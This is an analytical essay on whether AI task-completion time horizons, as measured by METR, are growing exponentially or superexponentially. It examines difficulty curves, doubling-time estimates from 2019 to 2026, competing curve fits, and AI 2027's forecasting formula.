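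*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes measuring horizons relative to human reliability instead. It argues that this human-relative horizon is probably growing hyperbolically, even though METR's horizons at a fixed success rate are probably growing exponentially. For example, suppose an AI is 0.8 logits better than people on one-minute tasks. If its success falls by 0.40 logits per doubling of task length and theirs by 0.38, it loses its lead only after 40 doublings, on tasks of about two million years. If both fell at the same rate, it would never lose its lead. Yet its 50% horizon could be a few hours in both cases. Superhuman performance is therefore not enough to put a ceiling on METR's D.

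AI 2027's forecasters later came to think that the main obstacle was flaws in the tests. Longer tasks are more likely to contain bugs or ambiguous instructions, which can make them impossible to complete reliably. On a hypothetical test without such flaws, they expect a sufficiently superhuman AI to have an infinite horizon. Lifland illustrates this by imagining a company's own engineers working 100 times faster, which would let them attempt each task about 100 times in the usual period. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

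This works only if the engineers can recognise a successful attempt and failures are independent. A single attempt's success rate must also stay above about 0.7% at every task length, or the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds will fall below half. With a constant hazard rate, the success rate drops below that level after about seven half-lives, so 100 attempts would make the horizon about seven times longer, but still finite.

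The meaning of an infinite horizon also depends on how much time the AI gets. titotal pointed out that a thousand-year task is one that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, and that a person with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. An AI that could do tasks of every length would seem implausibly powerful. Another commenter replied that the AI would also get proportionally more time, so it would not have to be any more of a superintelligence than the graduate.

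That makes an infinite horizon easier to accept but also less impressive. An AI working 30 times faster than a person would still need 33 years for a single thousand-year task. Lifland's stricter definition counts a success only if the AI uses no more than a proportionate share of computing power and is at least as fast as the median engineer who does similar work. METR has no speed requirement but limits how much text a model can process. Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that the limit was about eight million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If that limit stayed fixed as tasks got longer, D would eventually become very steep for a reason unrelated to skill.

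Human time becomes hard to interpret at these lengths. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many other mathematicians had failed. METR counts only successful attempts, so it would record this as a seven-year task. But people can't reliably do it in seven years, so an AI's failure at it would not show that the AI falls short of what people can reliably do in that time. An AI with a 50% horizon of ten years might already be better than any person at work of that length.

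Chess suggests that an AI's time horizon could become infinite without any jump in ability, although a reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that a finite system must always have a finite horizon. One could measure chess programs by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat them. This number would have risen steadily for decades, then become infinite at some point after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, because no amount of thinking time was enough for a person to win. The programs were still finite and still improving gradually.

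Another AI Futures Project reader argued that a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than any task one person could complete in a lifetime. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, or 11.5 doublings above the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach that horizon in about three and a half years. So AI's horizon could exceed any individual's working life without D bending. In August 2026, however, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to automate a leading AI company's coding.

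### Skills that apply at any length

Lifland's third argument tries to explain why the list of missing skills would run out. He divides skills into specialised knowledge and "long-horizon agency". Someone with a long project breaks it into parts, attempts one, and either moves on or tries again. If the part keeps failing, they revise the plan. A large part may need the same treatment. This takes skills such as planning, judging which directions are promising, and noticing mistakes. The AI Futures Project adds memory and the ability to learn new skills, and gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg building Facebook. Zuckerberg didn't need a separate skill of carrying out twenty-year projects, because he could program the site, raise money and hire people in stages.

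Lifland infers that going from a one-minute to a two-minute horizon depends mostly on knowledge, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 years would depend mostly on agency. Knowledge is piecemeal, so learning about one programming library helps little with the next. Agency skills are more alike, so he expects progress in them to carry over to many tasks at once.

Human performance is some evidence for this. The AI Futures Project observes that a good coder can write both short and long programs, while a poor coder can write neither. It also notes that people usually do better on a hard task when they have more time, whereas AIs stop improving on tasks beyond their horizon. METR found that human success falls with task length, but attributes this to people's unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. If that is right, human D may be flatter than METR's results suggest. But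 that curve would still describe people, who learned these skills in very different ways from AI.

Long tasks depend more on agency, but this doesn't by itself make each doubling easier. Current AIs are weaker in agency than in knowledge, so a shift towards agency could make D steeper. Lifland also has to assume that agency improves quickly for a given amount of compute. He calls this a best guess, and partly supports it by pointing out that it must eventually be true if horizons become infinite. To that extent, the argument from general skills depends on the argument about infinite horizons.

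General skills could also make difficulty rise steeply with task length and then level off. Suppose an AI needs a set of planning skills for any task longer than a week, so that extending its time horizon from a week to a month takes a gain of three logits in ability, and each later doubling takes only 0.1. If ability grows by 1.8 logits a year, the two doublings from a week to a month would take about ten months each, and later ones would take 20 days each. The trend would therefore slow sharply just before it sped up.

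Some supporters of the claim expect the bend to come at longer horizons than today's. Lifland's experience as a programmer suggests to him that substantial acceleration will begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He once estimated how hard successive doublings would be without looking at what the numbers implied for his forecast, and the estimates suggested that the forecast's formula made the early doublings get easier too quickly compared with the later ones. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, also describes substantially superexponential growth as plausible at around month-long horizons.

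The point where the superexponential range begins may depend on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AIs need less generality to reach that range on software tasks that are easy to check, because they can more easily spot their mistakes and recover from them. Easy checking also lets companies train directly on the results and lets the AI measure its own progress as it keeps working on a task. But easier recovery flattens D only if it helps more with each doubling of length, as the arithmetic of unrepaired errors showed.

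### New demands in long projects

All three arguments treat a long task as a larger version of a short one. Real projects that take several months often differ in kind from short tasks, and those differences could make D steeper.

One is learning on the job. A person who spends a year on a project knows far more about it at the end than at the beginning. titotal notes that someone facing a hundred-year task might take another degree, read the literature and find a mentor, and that the AI equivalent might be new training, which would in effect produce a new model. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency as the two limitations of current AI that seemed especially plausible to him. He said he wouldn't be surprised if recent progress had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, but he also thought human-level continual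 learning might be only a few years away.

Learning the context of a job could be a wall of the kind described above. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because that is roughly when new employees finish learning this context and start to produce economic value. An AI that could also learn it might extend its work to a second and third month as easily as a person does, but one that couldn't would get stuck at about the task length where its initial instructions are no longer enough.

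Most human tasks that take months also require collaboration, according to METR, while all of METR's own tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which the AI exchanges messages with a person over several turns. So D could flatten for self-contained tasks while steepening for ordinary jobs.

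Goals in real work are often unclear, too. In METR's tasks, the AI is told what to do, but Rein said in the AXRP interview that much of the challenge in real work is deciding what to do. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" and found that messier ones were harder for AI than their length alone would predict. Rein mentioned a colleague who would not call any of the tasks messy, because a program can score all of them. If typical year-long projects are messier than typical day-long ones, an average over real work will include this extra difficulty even if METR's curve does not.

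Feedback also arrives more slowly. An engineer finds out within minutes whether a function passes its tests, but may wait a year to learn whether customers wanted the product. Cotra wrote in a 2020 report, which the AI Futures Project quotes, that the longer an action's effects take to appear, the more data a model must process before it is clear whether a change made it better or worse. Slow feedback also weakens the skill that Lifland's argument relies on most, because an agent cannot correct a mistake it cannot yet notice.

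A new demand need not make every later doubling harder. Collaboration might add two logits just once, at task lengths of about a month. D would steepen there but could still flatten over later tenfold increases in task length. Growth would stay subexponential only if new demands kept arriving or existing ones kept getting harder. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic each gave subexponential growth a 10% probability. That seems low for horizons between a week and a year, where several of these demands first appear, but more reasonable for the very long run.

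### A test with matched tasks

The most direct test would give one model tasks that take people a day, a week and a month, all involving the same kind of work, with equally clear instructions and equally strict grading. Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of the day-long tasks and 50% of the week-long ones. Its log-odds of success then fall by 1.4 over 2.3 doublings of task length, or about 0.6 per doubling. A month is another 2.1 doublings, so the success rate on month-long tasks would show whether the log-odds keep falling at that rate.

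| Slope of D between a week and a month | Success on day-long tasks | Success on week-long tasks | Success on month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.3 | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| Stays at 0.6 | 80% | 50% | 22% |
| Rises to 1.0 | 80% | 50% | 11% |

A success rate near 35% would support Kokotajlo and Lifland, and one near 11% would support titotal. Neither result would establish whether D has a ceiling.

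The matching matters because test designers might flatten D by accident. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that it is much easier to make a problem long than to make it hard. A designer who needs a month-long programming task might take a week-long one and ask for four times as many features. Difficulty could then level off in the test while continuing to rise in real projects.

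A second set of tasks could add the missing demands one at a time. For example, the same month-long project could come with either a complete specification or a client who has to be questioned. If the model succeeded only slightly less often with the client, the general skills would be carrying over, as Lifland expects. Researchers could also give the model an expert's plan. If the plan helped a lot on month-long tasks but not on day-long ones, that would suggest planning was the main missing skill.

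The obstacle is cost. If tasks of equal length vary in difficulty as much as Moss estimated, distinguishing a slope of 0.3 from one of 0.6 would take about 95 tasks at each length, even if researchers knew every task's difficulty exactly. Timing one person on each would take about 20,000 hours, eight times as much human work as METR's original study. Researchers could save money on grading by using only software tasks that a program can check, but those are the tasks on which Redwood Research expects doublings to become easier soonest. A flat D on those tasks would not show what happens in work with slower feedback and less definite goals.

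## Testing whether growth is speeding up, and why

A test with matched month-long tasks would show how D changes beyond the lengths that AI can handle today. An easier check is whether doubling times have shrunk in the horizons measured since 2019, as they should have if growth is superexponential.

### Doubling times since 2019

Doubling times have shortened. The table includes August 2025 estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and METR's January 2026 estimates for recent models, as reported in the essay *METR Time Horizons*.

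| Estimate | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | METR's first 170 | 6.8 months |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | METR's first 170 | 6.1 months |
| Redwood Research | January to August 2025 | METR's first 170 | 4.4 months |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | Enlarged set of 228 | 6.4 months |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | Enlarged set of 228 | About 4 months |
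| METR, January 2026 | 2025 | Enlarged set of 228 | About 3 months |
| Moss, February 2026 | Those tested on the enlarged set | Enlarged set of 228 | 4.3 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Public models up to November 2026 | Newer, harder tasks | About 3.6 months |

A doubling time of 6.8 months multiplies horizons by about 3.4 a year, while one of 3.6 months multiplies them by ten.

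Estimates of the doubling time for a single year are noisy. For 2024, Greenblatt's estimate is 185 days, while Kwa and colleagues calculated 143 days using METR's own tasks. Even so, every estimate limited to 2024 or later is shorter than the long-run estimates. Errors in human times are unlikely to explain the whole difference. ErnestScribbler found that they change the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a drop from seven months to four is a change of more than 40%.

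The latest estimate uses different tasks because the old ones had become nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Joining horizons from the two sets of tasks into one trend would be misleading. The rise from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 27 hours for the best public models by November is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because the first number is very uncertain and the second comes from harder tasks.

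The choice of tasks also affects how surprising recent progress seems. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She deliberately went above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. Yet the 27 hours that METR measured in November, on different tasks, is close to her original median.

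### A smooth curve or a change of rate

Doubling times could have shortened because the growth rate changed just once, in about 2024, rather than because growth is superexponential. Some evidence supports a sudden change. When Moss combined METR's older and newer results, the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, produced a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well. He thought two straight lines meeting at about the time of OpenAI's o1 would fit METR's original plot better than one, but he did not fit such a model. A METR researcher commenting on his analysis guessed that the best fits for the period since 2019 would be a straight line and a power law that curves slightly upwards.

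Rough arithmetic shows why it is hard to tell whether growth sped up gradually or suddenly. Going from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 15.6 doublings in 93 months. A smooth curve fits this if its doubling time starts at 9.2 months and shrinks by about 6% with each doubling, ending at 3.6 months. This curve reaches the measured horizons of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within about five months of each model's release. A path with a doubling time of seven months until mid-2025 and 3.6 months afterwards is off by up to eight months for GPT-3.5 and by five or less for the others.

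These paths mix different sets of tasks, so neither is a serious fit. But they are nearly the same over the past and very different in the future. The smooth curve would reach infinity about five years after November 2026, while the path with two rates never would.

### What a formal comparison can show

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss more carefully compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. He kept D a straight line but let individual tasks be harder or easier than the line predicts.

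All four trends fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally well calibrated. But their forecasts were far apart. The table gives the average date at which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 125-year threshold is associated with the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

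| Ability trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-shaped curve | Almost never | Almost never |

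The first three trends differ by ten months on the shorter horizon and by more than two and a half years on the longer one. Moss warned that his intervals were too narrow because he had treated the human times as exact.

Moss's power law allowed for growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the data gave no support to slower growth. He also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, starting from a prior guess about when it would occur. Fitting the curve hardly changed the estimated date, so the data contained almost no information about when a singularity would occur, including whether one was near.

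Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that it was unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons, setting aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project mostly agreed with him about the historical data, though he would give the superexponential fit slightly more weight. He said the project's belief in superexponential growth came mainly from conceptual arguments, and that the evidence so far did little to distinguish it from exponential growth. He disagreed mainly with Hilton's doubts about general skills that apply at any task length.

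Hilton's 5% and Lifland's later 90% contradict each other less than they seem to, because Hilton was judging a curve fitted to past measurements, while Lifland's figure is for the underlying process, with growth measured against training inputs. If exponential and superexponential trends predict the data about equally well, the data should barely change anyone's view, whether they start at 45% because of the arguments about general skills or start elsewhere because they find those arguments weak.

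### A forecast of a plateau

The data also allowed a much more pessimistic reading. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, starts to slow at an inflection point, and levels off at a ceiling. Their fit placed the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

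A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this date implies a specific ceiling. On LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed horizons of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve would have passed through about 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at a little over three hours.

Models had already passed that ceiling when the paper came out. METR had published a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Two weeks after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon is now estimated at 12 hours. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours.

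Ge and colleagues' fit went wrong partly because they minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the few models with the longest horizons. Predicting ten minutes for GPT-4 instead of five, which is wrong by a factor of two, adds 25 to the total, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by only 10% adds 188. The curve therefore matched a year of recent models closely but was largely unaffected by whether horizons had grown exponentially among earlier ones.

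Their second model is harder to dismiss. In it, the horizon is the product of two abilities that follow separate sigmoids, one from the basic language model and one from training it to reason. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, because a new technology starts improving quickly as the previous one levels off. Growth stops when no new technology arrives. In their fit, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

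This second forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so there has been less time to test it. The 3.6-month doubling time in November is evidence against an early plateau, although a trend that includes older models would be slow to show one. The model's general lesson holds up better: past exponential growth might have depended on a supply of new methods, and the horizon data can't show whether that supply will continue.

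METR rejects logistic fits, arguing that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that, without a slowdown, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues is a good example of the second problem. They would probably accept that point, since they said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast. *Position*, a version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

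### Evidence that ability is rising faster

The doubling time is D′/a′, so it shrinks if ability accelerates or D flattens. We cannot tell which is happening from horizons alone, but a measure of ability that doesn't use task lengths can help.

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one such measure, also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. A flatter D would not produce this speedup, but the two measures could still share a bias, for instance if companies began to train harder on the kinds of coding and reasoning problems that many tests contain.

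METR's own plot supports the same conclusion. Its horizons track ability so closely that a bend in the plot mostly reflects a change in how fast ability is growing, so the flat stretch of D between two and 30 minutes can't explain much of the speed-up.

One possible explanation for faster growth is reinforcement learning, in which companies train models on tasks by rewarding successful attempts. Since o1-preview in September 2024, they have also used it to teach models to reason before answering. *METR Time Horizons* notes that horizons began to grow faster without a matching acceleration in compute spending. It attributes this to reinforcement learning having started as a small part of the training budget, which let companies expand it much faster than the budget as a whole. That would no longer be possible once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share, so the essay predicted that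 doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months gives 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, which would leave horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend. Ability would grow faster during those two years, then return to its earlier rate. Extrapolating from the initial acceleration alone would give a superexponential forecast that later proved wrong.

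The timing only partly supports reinforcement learning as the cause of the speed-up. The Epoch index sped up in early 2024, some months before o1-preview, although such a change can't be dated to the month. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might have produced eight-hour horizons by then, but he found progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. The expected slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, so if the boost from reinforcement learning has faded, something else has replaced it.

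AI's own contribution to research may be that replacement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, the speedup was about 1.9 times.

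METR attributes most of this speedup to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that progress may first have picked up for a mix of reasons, but that automation probably accounts for the large majority of the continued speedup. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

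dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump with no change in the growth rate would not fit. Mowshowitz argues that if the graph showed only public models, one could still claim that Mythos was a single step and the rate hadn't changed, but the unreleased internal models rule that out.

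Whether progress keeps accelerating after it speeds up depends on how much more useful AI becomes to researchers. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress without extra compute requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, this takes the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining the faster pace takes ever more labour because new ideas get harder to find, and she puts the multiple needed now at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12. If that multiple stopped growing, progress would drift back towards its old rate. If it grows fast enough, ability will keep accelerating, and horizons can grow superexponentially even if D is perfectly straight.

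The size of the increase at Anthropic is puzzling if D is flattening. If D were straight and ability rose 1.9 times as fast, a doubling time of 4.3 months would fall to 2.3 months. The latest measured figure is 3.6 months, which, taken literally, would mean D is getting steeper. The comparison is loose because the two estimates cover different companies and different tests, and a trend fitted partly to older models is slow to reflect a change. Still, horizons have not grown faster than we would expect from the gains in ability.

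### How a flattening curve would show up

There is a more direct way to look for a bend in D, which uses the horizons at 50% and 80% success. Difficulty equals ability at the 50% horizon and is ln(4), or 1.39 logits, lower at the 80% horizon. Subtracting one from the other gives

D(x₅₀) − D(x₈₀) = 1.39

The equation no longer contains ability, so the ratio between the horizons depends only on D. If D is a straight line with slope β, the horizons are always 1.39/β doublings apart. If D flattens, the ratio grows as models improve.

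The test depends on the logistic form, which Hilton has derived from a simple model. Suppose each subtask has a random difficulty and a task is as hard as its hardest subtask. The AI's ability is likewise the highest of several random draws, and a better AI gets more draws. If the task has n subtasks and the AI gets m draws, the highest of all m + n values is equally likely to be any of them, so the AI succeeds with probability m/(m + n). The log-odds of success are then ln(m) − ln(n), which is the logistic formula. If the number of subtasks is proportional to human time, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.69, and the 50% horizon is always four times the 80% horizon.

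To see how large a change to expect, suppose D has a slope of 0.6 at some starting horizon, roughly the average slope METR found across models in its original tests. Suppose also that the slope falls by 10% with each doubling of length, both below and above the starting horizon.

| Doublings since the start | Slope of D at the 50% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 4.2 |
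| 3.3 | 0.42 | 7.0 |
| 6.6 | 0.30 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 33 |

If the slope falls by 10% with each doubling, after 6.6 doublings it has halved and the ratio has more than tripled. An effect of that size should be visible in METR's data, which cover about 15 doublings. The falling slope would also eventually undermine the measure. When METR extended its method to other domains, it excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half the models had slopes below 0.25, because task length then predicts success too weakly. The slope would fall to that level after about eight doublings.

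A second clue is how long the 80% horizon takes to reach a length that the 50% horizon has already reached. This delay stays constant as long as ability rises linearly, even if D flattens, but it shortens if ability accelerates.

### What the published horizons show

The table compares pairs of horizons METR has published, including those tdo listed for o3 and GPT-5. The last column gives the slope that each ratio implies.

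| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 0.70 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 293 minutes | About 42 minutes | About 7 | About 0.5 |
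| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 14 | 0.37 |

From GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon doubled 6.6 times, as in the worked example. If D had flattened by 10% per doubling, the ratio would have grown from about 4 to about 14. The ratio actually grew from 3.6 to 3.9. Horizons over those three years therefore show no sign of steady flattening, and both ratios are close to the 4 that Hilton's model predicts.

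Since then the ratio has risen with every model in the table, as we would expect on Kokotajlo and Lifland's view if D began to bend at about an hour. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed the same change in METR's plots, where the 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower trend after o3 while the 50% horizons kept accelerating.

The change is too large to be mainly a bend in D, however. Suppose D had a slope of 0.70 up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and flattened steadily from there. To give Opus 4.6 a ratio of 14, the slope would have to fall by about 31% with each doubling. All task lengths beyond 14.5 hours would then add only about half a logit of difficulty in total. At 1.8 logits a year, models' ability would have risen by that much in roughly three months, and horizons would have been infinite by the summer of 2026. A single bend at one hour, from a slope of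 0.70 to 0.37, would not make horizons infinite. But it would have cut a four-month doubling time to about two months unless growth in ability had slowed at the same time, and the evidence on ability suggests the opposite.

Measurement problems can explain much of the increase. The published pairs all come from straight-line fits, so the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the fitted slope, and anything that disturbs the slope changes both horizons. Strong models' occasional failures on very easy tasks push the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. METR's March 2026 correction to its fits also lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 12 hours, which would reduce the ratio from 14 to about 11 if the 80% horizon were unchanged.

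The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. For Opus 4.5, the slope of 0.40 reported earlier implies a ratio of 11, while the figures in the table give about 7. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, Claude 3 Opus, a much weaker model from March 2024, had a 50% horizon of four minutes and an 80% horizon of 29 seconds, a ratio of about 8. Large ratios are therefore not limited to the strongest models.

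Random errors in human times make D look flatter than it is, especially for strong models. In the discussion of Moss's analysis, a statistician who works with METR said that people had timed only about five of the 30 or so longest tasks. He recalled hearing that, for tasks with both a timing and an estimate, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, that figure implies a typical error of 1.9 doublings. Errors of that size would reduce a true slope of 0.6 to about 0.5 and widen the ratio from 5 to nearly 7, with no change in D. They affect weak models less because the tasks near those models' horizons are short, and METR has timed more of the short tasks. The same statistician had built a model that treated timed and estimated tasks separately. Its 80% horizons for the best recent models at the time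 were about twice as long as METR's.

The delay between one model reaching a task length at 50% success and a later model reaching it at 80% doesn't settle the matter either. This delay has stayed at about a year. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, and Opus 4.5 reached about that length at 80% success a little under a year later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 63 minutes were also about a year apart. GPT-4's 80% horizon, 37 seconds on the enlarged set, matched GPT-3.5's 50% horizon after a year. A constant delay, combined with a widening ratio between the two horizons, is the pattern a flattening D would produce. But failures on easy tasks lengthen the recent delays by lowering the 80% horizons, and progress was unusually fast in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

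A better test would compare all models at the same task lengths. If D is fixed, the difference in log-odds between four-hour and eight-hour tasks should be the same for every model, whether or not D is curved. If D is curved, the difference between eight-hour and 16-hour tasks should be smaller, but still the same for every model. In OpenAI's workplace data, the slope between the same two groups of tasks changed from March to October, so D was changing over time unless the shift came from changes in what staff delegated.

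Naam uses the same company's records to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend are far too fast. He estimates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. This gap could reflect messier work and unclear instructions more than the shape of D. But a forecaster who expects faster horizon growth because D flattens should also expect reliable performance to keep falling further behind as long as the flattening continues.

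METR's shared-slope fit and the curve Nguyen and Fithian estimated both pool information across models, and on METR's tasks they give little support to such flattening so far. Faster growth in ability is the better-supported explanation for the shorter doubling times since 2024. There are too few accurately timed tasks longer than about a day for the ratio test to detect even a substantial bend in that range.

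## Putting the assumption into a forecast

Existing tasks provide little evidence about D beyond about a day, so anyone who forecasts longer horizons has to assume a shape for it. In several influential forecasts, a single parameter determines most of that shape. AI 2027's April 2025 forecast used one of the simplest rules for its superexponential case, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

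### The 10% rule

Let T₀ be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Solving for n and putting the result into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives the horizon at any time t:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when α is 0.1), so the horizon goes to infinity as t approaches T₀/α and the bracket shrinks to zero.

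The forecast started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. It reaches 38 hours after two years, about five years of work after three years, and more than nine million years of work after 44 months. Beyond 45 months, the formula raises a negative number to a fractional power, so titotal got a complex number when calculating the horizon for 2030.

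The forecasters needed the curve only up to the point where AI became a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. Lifland thought this would require an 80% horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought a horizon of a month and a half would be enough. The table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach each threshold, not counting any speed-up from AI doing research.

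| Change in each doubling time | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 56 | 109 | Never |
| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 30 |

For Lifland's threshold, the 10% rule halves the wait, from 73 months to 37. For Jurkovic's, it shortens the wait by only 16 months, because that threshold is ten doublings away instead of 16. Yet the original forecast fixed α at 10%, with no range, and its authors circulated a graph captioned with 15%. Lifland conceded that the graph did not represent the model closely, and gave α a range in an update the following month.

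Early results fell short of the rule's forecast. The rule predicts an 80% horizon of 115 minutes one year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months predicts 95 minutes. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released almost exactly a year later, was 63 minutes. Occasional failures on easy tasks may have lowered that estimate, but the starting doubling time was probably also too short.

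### Why the starting point hardly matters

titotal's main mathematical objection was that the date of the singularity, T₀/α, doesn't contain the starting horizon. A reader of AI 2027 had tried the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and still got superhuman coders within about a decade in the median run. By the formula alone, the change doesn't delay the infinite horizon at all. It delays the ten-year horizon by about eight months, from 37 months to 45, although there are 36 more doublings to get through. At a constant doubling time, those doublings would take over 13 years.

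This absurd-looking result follows from the bounded difficulty curve described earlier, on which all future doublings together add only ten times as much difficulty as the next one. Changing H₀ but not T₀ means assuming that the next doubling is as easy at 15 nanoseconds as at 15 minutes, which shifts the whole curve, including its ceiling.

Moving the starting point along a fixed curve gives a very different answer. Starting 36 doublings further back makes each doubling about 43 times as hard, so the first would take 16 years and the time horizon would become infinite in about 163 years.

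The natural defence of the forecast is therefore that its parameters were chosen for the horizons of early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to another starting point. That answers the nanosecond example, but smaller changes to the starting horizon still have oddly little effect. If the true starting horizon had been 7.5 minutes, which is within METR's usual margin of error, a forecast with a constant doubling time would put every date 4.5 months later. Under the 10% rule with the same T₀, the date of the ten-year horizon would move by less than one month. The forecast also gave no error bars for H₀, but under this rule they would barely have affected the forecast dates.

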